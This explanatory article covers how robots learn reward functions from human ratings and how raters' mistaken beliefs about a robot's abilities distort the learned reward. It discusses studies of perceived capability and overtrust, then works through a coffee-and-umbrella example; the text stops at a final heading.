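# Learning from human ratings of robot behaviour when the rater misjudges what the robot can do

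## How robots learn from ratings, and where the rater's beliefs come in

Learning from human ratings gives a robot its goals without anyone having to write them out. The robot carries out a task several times, a person scores each run, and a learning algorithm infers from the scores what the person wants. This works well only if the scores reflect the person's wishes. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give an example where they don't. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean most kinds of floor, but it may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it to grip. It therefore cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. The owner, who doesn't know about this problem, sees a dirty living room and gives a low score to a run they would have rated highly had they known the robot's limits.

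An owner can also make the opposite error. Suppose the robot does get stuck in the living room but cleans it while slipping about. An owner who believes the robot cleans only one room at a time may rate this poor run highly. In both cases the owner wants a clean house and is wrong only about the robot. But the algorithm receives only the scores, so it may treat the owner's mistaken belief as a preference.

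### The learning loop

The person who scores the runs is the rater, and each run that the robot shows is a demonstration. (Researchers also use that word for a person showing the robot how to do a task; "human demonstration" keeps the two apart.) The loop has four steps:

1. The robot produces demonstrations, which in the early rounds may be clumsy or simply random.
2. The rater gives each one a rating on a scale, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", or compares two and picks the better.
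3. A program fits a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number for how much the rater wants it, so that well-rated demonstrations add up to high totals.
4. A second program trains a policy, the robot's rule for choosing actions, to collect as much of that reward as it can.

The new policy can then produce demonstrations for the next round. Some teams run this process once, on stored recordings, and others repeat it many times.

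In step 3, the program turns ratings into a supposed preference. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method in which the program takes one demonstration from each rating class, adds up the reward that the current reward function assigns to it, and ranks the demonstrations by their totals. It then compares the ranks with the rater's marks. If three demonstrations have the marks 1, 2 and 0, and the reward function ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is the mean of the squared differences, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The program adjusts the reward function to reduce this error, without using the rater's reasons for the marks.

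One reason to use ratings is that the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, usually relies on human demonstrations. It infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that good demonstrations are scarce in robotics because some tasks take expertise, and steering an arm with many joints by remote control is hard even for people who know exactly what they want. Even a skilled demonstration may not show what the person wants from the robot. Bıyık cites work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so a faithful copy of their driving would not please them.

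Watching a robot and scoring it takes much less effort than operating it. The eight people who rated simulated robots for Kharyal and colleagues put their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is unsurprising, though the sample is small. Ratings also carry more information than comparisons. A choice between two demonstrations yields a single bit and cannot express that both were bad. The drawback is that people who could never operate the robot can still rate it, and they have had the least opportunity to learn what it can do.

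In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues taught a real Franka robot arm to put a cube in a bowl, fold shorts, move toast to a plate with a spatula and set a table. Raters compared pairs of full recordings separately on each quality they chose to name, such as speed, care or hygiene. For the toast task, they made 1,477 comparisons from 295 pairs, using 41 different labels for the qualities. Across the four tasks, the resulting policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points.

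The other system generates gestures for Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks with people. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds with 50 new participants in each. Every participant watched 20 videos and rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers used the ratings and comments to retrain the language model that writes Pepper's movement code. The feedback had quick and rather literal effects. The robot hardly moved its arms in the second round after some people objected to the arm movements in the first.

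Lee and colleagues also took a precaution relevant to the vacuum cleaner example. They gave participants a link to the documentation of Pepper's joints, so that nobody would ask for a movement the robot cannot make. However, someone who only skims a page of joint limits may not come to understand correctly what the robot can do.

### The basic terms

In the vacuum cleaner example, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which rooms are clean, and whether it is stuck. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving through the living-room door. The *dynamics*, or transition function, written $T$, give the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. For example, "drive forward" might work 99 times in 100 on carpet and 20 times in 100 on hardwood (these numbers are invented).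 A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one demonstration.

Gong and Zhang write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \Phi(s)$$

The features $\Phi$ are properties of the state that the designer picks in advance. The algorithm has to learn the weights $w$, which express how much the rater cares about each feature. For example, the features could be the share of the floor that is clean and whether the robot is stuck (1 if stuck, 0 if not), with weights 10 and −5. A state with 80% of the floor clean then has a reward of 8 if the robot is free and 3 if it is stuck. The sum of rewards along a trajectory is its *return*; most methods shrink later rewards slightly with a discount factor. Gong and Zhang compute the reward with a weighted sum, while Torne and colleagues use a large neural network.

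A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. At the living-room door, the robot might turn away nine times in ten and drive in once. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. A close relative, the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

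$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the Q-value at the door is 7 for turning away and 2 for driving in. The value of being at the door is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, so turning away has an advantage of +0.5 and driving in has an advantage of −4.5.

What remains is a link between what raters want and what they answer. People do not pick the better option every time, so most methods use a *softmax* rule, also known as the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. It gives the probability that the rater chooses demonstration 1, with return $R_1$, over demonstration 2, with return $R_2$:

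$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_1)}{\exp(\beta R_1) + \exp(\beta R_2)}$$

Bıyık calls $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$, the rater chooses at random. If two demonstrations have returns of 8 and 7, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a rater with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time.

### Two mistaken beliefs, and how they differ from noise

The definition of the Q-value shows where the rater's beliefs about the robot come in. To judge whether turning away from the living room was a good decision, the owner has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Besides the owner's wishes, that estimate depends on what the owner believes each action leads to and what they believe the robot will do afterwards, and either belief can be wrong.

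A *dynamics belief* is a belief about what the robot's actions lead to. The owner who thinks that the vacuum cleaner grips hardwood has a false dynamics belief. Shaheen, West and Zhang describe another case in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. People steer a robot away from a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous, and the algorithm infers that they like long routes.

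A *capability belief* is a rater's idea of how well the robot will choose and carry out its actions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) illustrates it with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long detour. A rater who knows what the steering does and where the edge is may choose the short road because they believe the trained car will drive without error. If the trained car still makes small driving errors, the rater's choice can send it over the cliff. The paper formally defines the belief as the Q-values of the policy that the rater imagines the robot will have after training.

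The rater's beliefs about dynamics and about capability overlap somewhat. Q-values depend on the dynamics as well as the policy, so a mistake about the floor would also change the rater's estimate of them, and Dandekar and colleagues include a robot's physical limits among the restrictions on its capabilities. A workable test is to consider what the rater gets wrong about a given action. The rater has a false dynamics belief if they are wrong about what follows from the action, and a false capability belief if they are wrong about whether the robot will choose it or carry it out properly.

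The owner's belief about the floor affects the rating only if the owner judges the robot's decision, not just the outcome. An owner who scores only the outcome is right to mark down a dirty living room, whatever they believe about the floor. A reward function that matches this score would put weight on a clean living room, and a robot trained on it with the true dynamics would still stay out. Standard methods assume that people rate this way, judging, as Dandekar and colleagues put it, only what actually happened in the trajectory. But an owner who thinks "it should have gone in" is judging the robot's conduct against what it supposedly could have done, so the low mark is for the decision to turn away. A program that works with the true, slippery floor can match that mark only by distorting the preference, for example by inferring that the owner does not mind a stuck robot. Gong and Zhang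 assume that people rate in this second way, and their example depends on it.

Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of random noise, but not of a mistaken belief that shifts every rating the same way. Suppose a well-informed owner would give a run 4 out of 5, and mood and inattention move each mark up or down by about a point. The average of 100 such marks will typically be within about 0.1 of 4. If a false belief also takes two points off every mark, the average will be near 2, and a thousand more marks will only bring it closer to 2. Gong and Zhang call such ratings "biased (not just noisy)". Asking more people helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and a robot that misleads one person may well mislead the next in the same way.

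### The matched-dynamics assumption

Most methods for learning a reward function assume that the rater's model of the dynamics is identical to the true one, which Shaheen and colleagues call the *matched-dynamics assumption*. If that holds, the algorithm can treat every rating as coming from someone who knows exactly what the robot's actions lead to, and only the reward function is unknown. Gong and Zhang dropped the assumption in 2020 with a method called GeReL, which infers the rater's preference and mistaken belief together. Most later work has kept the assumption, often without the researchers recognising that they were making one.

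Part of the reason is probably the notation. The standard description of a decision problem contains one transition function, $T$. Kharyal and colleagues adapt it to human ratings by adding the number of rating classes and the set of rated trajectories, but they keep a single $T$, which leaves no symbol for what the rater thinks $T$ is. The assumption that the rater knows $T$ was also easier to accept in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which took its data from experts operating the machine. Somebody who operates a machine well presumably knows what the controls do, but a stranger watching a video is much less likely to know.

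The fitting procedure also hides the problem. When ratings conflict with the robot's true dynamics, a method can treat the rater as more erratic or distort the reward function to fit the ratings. Shaheen and colleagues describe both outcomes, and neither looks like a failure. This may have happened in the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, where participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that the simulator's own reward scored about the same. The researchers took this as a sign of real preferences that the simulator's reward misses. They may be right, but wrong ideas about how the simulated robot moves could produce the same pattern, and the ratings alone are not enough to show which explanation is correct.

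Testing did little to expose the assumption, because researchers often replace the human rater with a program that computes ratings from the trajectory's true reward and so cannot hold false beliefs about the robot. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors.

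## Why people misjudge what a robot can do

Human raters, unlike simulated ones, have to form their own idea of what a robot can do, and few people have handled one. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 186 people in the United States how much they had interacted with robots, and the average answer was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. People with so little experience judge a robot by its body, its voice, a video they once saw, and perhaps one or two attempts at the task, any of which can mislead them.

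### Shape and face

In *FFAB*, Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) named the best-known of these errors the *form–function attribution bias*. It is the habit of inferring what a robot can do from what it looks like. A robot with fingers seems able to grasp even if the fingers don't move, and a robot with eyes seems able to see even if the eyes are painted on. The inference works well enough for animals, but a designer can give a robot a face just to make it look friendly.

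Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested how a robot's looks affect the mind people imagine it has. They showed each of 180 UK residents a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's HSR (which has one arm with a gripper), the humanoid Nao, or the lifelike Nadine. The robots score about 10, 46 and 97 respectively on a 100-point scale of human likeness. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each. Most of the 1,800 explanations credited the robot with a mind, whichever robot was shown, and the share was higher the more human the robot looked.

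Participants in this study did not have to obey or use a robot, so their answers are evidence only of what they believed. The answers were based on a photograph and concern mental abilities more than physical ones. Still, an explanation such as "The robot noticed the fuel tank was low" presupposes a sensor that the robot may not have.

People don't always expect more of a robot that looks more human. In Gong and Zhang's coffee-delivery study, raters thought a humanoid was more likely to spill than a wheeled robot, but the wheeled robot was actually more likely to spill. The effect of a robot's appearance can also depend on the task. Grassini and colleagues (2026) found that people judged masculine-looking robots more suitable for stereotypically masculine tasks, but appearance made no difference for stereotypically feminine tasks.

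A robot's appearance may influence people's judgements most before the robot has done anything. *Beyond embodiment* tested efficient and inefficient behaviour in three very different robots: the humanoid Nao, a small wheeled robot called Duckiebot, and the ball-shaped Sphero BOLT. Efficient behaviour raised people's ratings of the robots' intelligence and competence, and there was strong evidence that the size of this effect did not depend on the robot's body.

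### Voice and fluency

Cha and her co-authors tested whether speech changes what people think a robot can do with its hands. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes beside it. The robot kept silent, gave warnings ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted about a basketball game, or both warned and chatted. In half of the videos, it dropped the meal. Each participant saw two of the eight videos and rated how capable each robot was of 14 physical jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care.

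Speech raised the average physical rating from 4.35 to 4.74 out of 7. Talking does not improve a robot's grip, so at least one of those averages must be wrong. The earlier *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (Cha, Dragan and colleagues, 2014) reported an increase of 0.58 points with 48 people. It gives exactly the same average age and familiarity with robots as the larger study, so it may not be an independent replication.

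Ratings also depended on the kind of speech. People rated the chatty version higher than the one that gave warnings when the robot succeeded (5.59 versus 5.18), but lower when it dropped the meal (3.93 versus 4.14). Some participants commented that the warnings "revealed its limitations", whereas small talk had led them to expect more.

That robot followed a script, but a robot that runs on a language model can improvise, and what it says about itself may be false. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk between people and a robot working together, one participant mentioned some lost holiday photographs. The robot answered that memories are what count, and the participant thought this "really intelligent". Another participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past a certain building. It replied that it probably was, though it had no grounds for saying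 so. These are anecdotes and don't show how often such things happen.

*Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reviewed published prompts for language-model robots and found none that described the robot's body, stated its limits (such as what it can sense or where it can move), or disclosed to users that a language model was producing its words. If someone asks such a robot whether it can lift a box, the answer may reflect what robots in general are like more than what its own arm can lift.

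### Publicity, hearsay and other robots

Most people have met few robots, so much of their experience of them comes from a screen. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster and colleagues studied how 160 people responded to four popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and one of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities influence whether people see a robot as having a mind more than its appearance does. Watching the advanced robots also changed people's attitudes towards future artificial intelligence, so an impression of one machine can carry over to others. However, participants were not asked to predict what a particular robot could do.

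Hearing about a robot's deeds can change how people see its face. *Friendly or hostile?*, from Science of Intelligence, describes an online experiment in which 60 people looked at robot faces while listening to short stories about the robots' good, bad or neutral deeds. The same neutral face looked friendlier or more hostile depending on the story. This is a belief about character rather than ability, since a rater could think a robot well-meaning but clumsy.

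With current home robots, even an accurate video may mislead. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by an employee for chores the robot can't yet do alone. Someone who doesn't know about the employee and watches a NEO clear a table will credit the robot with a person's skill. Figure AI reports that its robot completed whole tasks 56% of the time in 30 homes it had never been in. That rate is impressive for robotics but far below what most people would accept from a cleaner.

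### Overtrust: following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied misplaced trust in robots using a staged fire. Volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room, and the researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. According to an account quoted in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. On the way to the meeting room, the robot led some of the volunteers into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

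All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, even though it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure with a few more volunteers. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three used the marked emergency exit.

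That participants followed the robot is much stronger evidence of compliance than of belief. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told CBS News that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do", and he may be right. But participants could have had other reasons to follow the robot, even if they thought it was useless. CBS News also reports that the researchers think participants saw the robot as an authority figure, and people sometimes obey an authority whose judgement they doubt. Some participants may also have followed out of politeness, or just to finish the experiment.

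To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask people what they think as well as watch what they do. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) did both in two online experiments with 106 and 129 people, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants went through a virtual building twice and chose each time whether to have a robot guide. The robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In the first experiment, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the second, participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

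One bad trip cut the share of people who said they trusted the robot by 53 percentage points in both experiments. Their choices were another matter:

| | Chose the robot again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Money bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the bonus experiment, 20 of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot did not say they trusted it. Twelve of those 20 were just curious. In the simulated emergency, people's choices matched their reported trust more closely, presumably because they were less willing to act on curiosity when escaping a fire.

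Oddly, half of the people in the virtual emergency abandoned a bad guide, while nobody in the smoky corridor did. This may be because people in the virtual experiment were explicitly asked to choose, whereas those in the corridor had to take some initiative to ignore the robot.

### Undertrust: expecting too little

People can also fail to give a robot credit for a real ability, which Cha and her co-authors call "under-perception". They showed participants two videos of the same meal-fetching task, one lasting 2.3 minutes and the other half as long. The faster robot was well beyond what robots could do at the time. Participants noticed the difference, but their average rating of the robot's physical ability rose only from 3.66 to 4.00 out of 7. Some said it was still not fast enough. The evidence is slight, since the researchers recruited only 20 people and the paper gives inconsistent figures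 for how many were included in the analysis.

People can refuse a robot's help without undertrusting it. In *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), an earlier study of speed, some participants trusted the robot but preferred to do the job themselves. The people who left a bad guide in the virtual building were not expecting too little of it either, because the researchers had programmed it to fail again in the second round.

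The 30% who turned down the robot in the virtual emergency before seeing it move are a better candidate. Many participants said they didn't want to trust a machine with their lives. Refusing was a mistake for those who would have had the good guide, which could reach the exit in half the available time, but they had no way of knowing which guide they would get.

### Why one task is a poor guide to another

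A person who can discuss basketball while walking through a kitchen can almost certainly carry a meal out of it, and raters seem to assume that such abilities go together in robots too. Cha and her co-authors suggest this as a reason why speech raised ratings of the robot's physical abilities. But engineers build a robot's speech and its grip separately, so either can be excellent while the other is poor.

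The same problem arises between two physical tasks. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines robots that run on foundation models, which are general-purpose systems meant to carry out a wide range of requests. The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept the data from 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a banana from the stove to the sink, and received different combinations of information about how well the robot did. Participants said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a real recording of it succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the recording at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's true success rate.

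Eighty-four percent of participants said it was useful to know how often the robot had succeeded at a similar task, compared with 79 percent for its success rate on the task itself, which the researchers presented as the robot's own estimate. But only the success rate on the task itself made people's predictions significantly more accurate.

Two tasks that look alike to a person can be quite different for the robot. It may fail at one because it doesn't recognise the object, and at another because it recognises the object but can't grasp it. A viewer who has only seen the robot put away a can will not know which of these problems to expect with a bottle.

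Even participants who had the success rate for the task predicted the outcome correctly only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, though the comparison is a bit unfair because the researchers counted a "neutral" answer as a prediction of failure. When participants were most confident, the robot's average success rate was still only about 76%.

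### How far experience corrects the error

*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on the design of humanoid robots, argues that people's expectations move towards what they repeatedly see a robot do. That is plausible, and even a single failure certainly has an effect. In the meal-fetching experiment, people gave robots that dropped the meal an average physical rating of 4.04, compared with 5.30 for those that succeeded, a difference about three times as large as the effect of speech. The ratings also covered laundry and lawn work, so one dropped meal lowered people's opinion of abilities they had not seen tested. Seeing a failure can therefore lead people to overgeneralise again while correcting their original misjudgment.

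Experience also helps only if people recognise the robot's failures. After a pilot study, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had to discard several kinds of failure because participants did not recognise them. When the robot kept driving into a wall, participants did not understand that it was stuck. When it searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, some followed it for more than 15 minutes. Even in the final bonus experiment, six of the 42 people who went back to a bad guide had not realised that it had performed badly.

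Luck can also mislead people. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time, like Figure's, has an 18% chance of succeeding three times in a row ($0.56^3 \approx 0.18$), and someone who sees those three runs has good reason to think it reliable. Even after 20 runs, the observed success rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Sheidlower and colleagues leave open whether people's confidence eventually matches a robot's real performance with repeated use.

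Watching the outcome may not be the best way for people to learn what a robot can do. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 150 people taught a virtual robot. Feedback that took account of what they were trying to teach worked better than feedback on performance alone.

### Errors that raters share

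Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters, so it leaves the errors they share, including those caused by a robot's speech and appearance. The 0.39 points that speech added in the meal-fetching experiment are a difference between averages, so individual differences have already cancelled out. The most widely shared error is probably the tendency to judge robots by human standards, since every rater is human.

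Other errors are more personal. One rater might distrust machines in general, while another used to own a robot that worked well, and their mistakes may partly offset each other. Publicity causes errors that only some raters share, because it misleads everyone who saw the same video. Shared errors may also differ between countries. Kopecka and Such recruited only UK residents, to limit the influence of culture and language, so their findings may not hold elsewhere.

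Even a modest overlap between raters' errors matters a great deal. Suppose that each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ raters then has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If raters' errors are independent, their correlation $\rho$ is 0, and the variance of the average error shrinks towards zero as raters are added. If $\rho$ is 0.2 (an invented figure), the variance never falls below $0.2\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one rater's error, and the average of 100 raters is about as precise as the average of five independent ones.

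The way researchers collect ratings also affects $\rho$. If each rater watches different runs of the robot, some will see a lucky streak and others an unlucky one, and these errors tend to cancel. If all of them watch the same few recordings, a lucky or unlucky streak tends to push their errors in the same direction.

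## How a mistaken belief changes the rating and the reward learned from it

A rater's false belief does harm only if it changes the rating. Whether it does depends on how people turn what they watched into a score, which nobody can observe directly. A learning algorithm must therefore assume a model of the rater to infer a reward function from ratings.

### Three models of the rater

The most common model, *partial return*, applies the softmax rule to the total reward of each clip. That total depends only on what happens in the clip, so the model predicts the same answers whatever the rater believes about the robot's dynamics.

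Partial return can give odd results, though. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall, one where the car is about to crash and another where it escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it doesn't include a penalty yet, but most people would surely prefer the second. Partial return also gives high scores to bad decisions that turn out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

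Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and the Q-value under the best possible policy. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0, and each mistake increases the regret. The softmax rule uses the negative of the regret in place of the return.

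The rater's belief affects regret through both $Q^*$, which depends on what they think the action leads to, and $V^*$, which depends on what they think the robot could have achieved instead. Knox and colleagues calculate both from the true dynamics. They acknowledge that this assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely if they have little expertise. For a misinformed rater, both must be calculated from the dynamics the rater believes in, $\hat T$. Regret also assumes that the robot behaves perfectly after the clip ends, whereas the belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues uses whatever behaviour the rater expects.

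Unfortunately, the regret model, in which false beliefs can change the rating, also seems to describe people better. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid-based game and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. They had trained the participants beforehand, and every action in the game had a fixed result, so this is evidence about informed raters. Uninformed raters probably still judge decisions, but the experiment didn't test that.

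In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) also consider a mixture of the two models. It scores a clip by its total reward, plus the value of the state where the clip ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. (This version assumes that the rater knows the dynamics, but a similar model called bootstrapped return doesn't.) If two demonstrations start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, the starting values cancel and the ending values are zero. False beliefs about what the robot can do would then not affect how people who rate this way compare the two.

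Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people's ratings closer to partial return or to regret by training them, and in some settings just by changing the question. The rater's belief may therefore affect the answer less when the question is "which result is better?" than when it is "which robot made better decisions?"

Gong and Zhang wrote their model for ratings on a scale. It assumes that the rater first works out how the robot ought to behave, given what the rater wants and what they believe about the dynamics. This gives an expected policy $\hat\pi$, a softmax over the values of the available actions. The rater then checks the demonstration against it:

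$$\text{rating} = M \cdot \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

$M$ is the highest possible rating, and the rest of the formula is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the expected policy $\hat\pi$ gives to the robot's $n$ actions. The learner allows for random noise around this value. The false belief affects the rating through $\hat\pi$, which the rater works out using $\hat T$ instead of the true dynamics.

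The geometric mean keeps long runs from scoring lower just for being long, but a single surprising action can lower the score a lot. If a run has ten actions and the rater expected each with probability 0.9, it scores 4.5 out of 5. If one of the ten had a probability of 0.01 instead, the score drops to 2.9. The rule also leaves out luck, so two robots that take the same actions get the same score even if one spills the coffee. Real raters seem unlikely to score this way. Gong and Zhang assumed the rule and did not test it against other models.

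This way of rating also cannot give faultless behaviour the top mark when several actions are equally good, because those actions have to share the probability. If a robot crossing a room has two equally good actions at every step, each has a probability of at most 0.5, so the robot gets at most 2.5 out of 5 even if it makes no mistakes. With four equally good actions at each step, it would get at most 1.25.

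Dividing each action's probability by the probability of the most likely action in the same state would fix this. Under softmax with $\beta = 1$, the quotient is $\exp(Q^* - V^*)$, so the rating becomes the maximum rating times $\exp(-\text{average regret})$, where regret is calculated from the rater's beliefs. Gong and Zhang's rule is therefore close to the regret model, but adds a penalty when other actions were available.

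### A worked example: coffee in the rain

A simplified version of Gong and Zhang's coffee-delivery task, with invented numbers, shows how a false belief leads to a false preference. It is raining. If the robot carries an umbrella, it stays dry but may spill the coffee. If it goes without, it gets wet but never spills. The rater would take off 10 points for a spill and 4 for a wet robot.

The true chance of a spill with the umbrella is 0.1, so using it costs 1 point on average, which is much better than 4. But the rater believes the chance is 0.7. To them, the umbrella is worth −7 and going without is worth −4. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax rule gives the umbrella a probability of

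$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-7} + e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

There is only one decision, so the geometric mean is the probability of the chosen action. The demonstration with the umbrella scores about 0.24 out of 5, and the one without it scores about 4.76.

| Demonstration | Partial return | Regret if the rater believes 0.1 | Regret if the rater believes 0.7 | Gong and Zhang's rating if the rater believes 0.7 |
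|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, no spill | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Umbrella, spill | −10 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 |
| No umbrella, wet robot | −4 | 3 | 0 | 4.76 |

Now take a learner that knows what a spill costs and wants to find $w$, the cost of a wet robot. It assumes that the rater knows the true spill chance of 0.1. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings equals the difference in value between the two actions, and $\ln(0.24/4.76)$ is about −3. The learner takes the umbrella to be worth −1 and going without to be worth $-w$, so the difference is $w - 1$. It has to solve

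$$w - 1 = -3$$

which gives $w = -2$. A cost of −2 is a gain of 2, so the learner infers that the rater likes the robot to be wet.

How far the estimate moves depends on how wrong the rater is. If the rater believes that the spill chance is $b$, the learner arrives at

$$w_{\text{learned}} = 4 - 10(b - 0.1)$$

The robot starts leaving the umbrella behind once $b$ exceeds 0.4, because the learned penalty for getting wet falls below 1, the average penalty for using the umbrella. Once $b$ exceeds 0.5, the learned penalty becomes negative, so the robot prefers getting wet to staying dry.

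In the rain, a robot trained on this reward does what the misinformed rater expected. It leaves the umbrella behind and loses an average of 4 points a trip instead of 1, and the rater may well be satisfied. The reversal becomes obvious only when the robot uses the reward elsewhere. If it has no umbrella and must choose between a covered walkway and an open yard, it will cross the yard because it counts getting wet as a gain of 2 points. The rater never wanted that, even with the mistaken belief.

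The error ends up in the penalty for getting wet only because the learner can adjust nothing else. If it also had to learn the spill penalty $c$, the equation would be $w - 0.1c = -3$. The correct $w$ of 4 would then fit, but only with a spill penalty of 70, which could make the robot far too careful with coffee on dry days. If the learner knew both penalties and could adjust only the rationality coefficient $\beta$, it would need $\beta = -1$. Most methods allow no value below 0, so the learner would set $\beta$ to 0 and treat the rater as choosing at random.

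A learner that assumes partial return has the same problem, even though it makes no use of the dynamics. For example, a rater who judges by regret might compare the wet run with an umbrella run that didn't spill, and pick the umbrella run only 4.7% of the time. The learner gives the umbrella run a total of 0 and the wet run a total of $-w$, so it can match that percentage only if $w = -3$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this confusion, which arises when people compare clips by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return. In the umbrella example, the rater mistakenly sees a 3-point disadvantage in using the umbrella, and the learner interprets it as a liking for rain.

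### Why more ratings make the learner surer of the wrong answer

A Bayesian learner starts with some belief in every possible reward function. After each rating, it multiplies its belief in each reward function by the probability of that rating under that function, then rescales. With more ratings, its belief concentrates on the reward function whose predictions come closest to the actual ratings. This is the true reward function if the learner has the right model of the rater, but the one with $w = -2$ if it uses the wrong spill chance.

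With the same one-point noise as in the vacuum cleaner example, 100 ratings of each demonstration give an estimate of −2 with a standard error of about 0.3, and 10,000 ratings of each reduce it to 0.03. A learner that reports its own uncertainty will then report almost none, even though the true value of 4 is about 190 standard errors from its estimate.

The error also doesn't show up in the fit. With $w = -2$, the learner predicts average ratings of 0.24 and 4.76, which match the rater's averages exactly. Individual ratings differ from these predictions only by ordinary noise, so an engineer who checks the model on new ratings of the same two demonstrations will find that it predicts them very well.

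Showing the rater different demonstrations can help more than collecting extra ratings of the same ones. Suppose the learner also gets as many comparisons between the covered walkway and the open yard as it has between umbrella and no umbrella. The new comparisons don't involve an umbrella, so the false belief doesn't affect them, and the rater picks the walkway 98% of the time. The learner must fit one value of $w$ to both sets, and the best compromise is about 0.56. It no longer infers that the rater likes a wet robot, though the robot will still leave the umbrella behind.

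This time, someone who checked the model's predictions would know that something was wrong with it. The compromise predicts that the rater will choose the walkway 64% of the time and the umbrella 39% of the time, but the real figures are 98% and 5%. The learner itself would probably treat the discrepancy as noise, since it can't represent a false belief.

The reversal can also occur without such convenient numbers. Gong and Zhang found that two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned the opposite of a simulated rater's reward. However, their simulated raters were badly wrong, and some had "up" and "down" reversed. Most real misjudgments are presumably milder.

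### Can a small error do serious harm?

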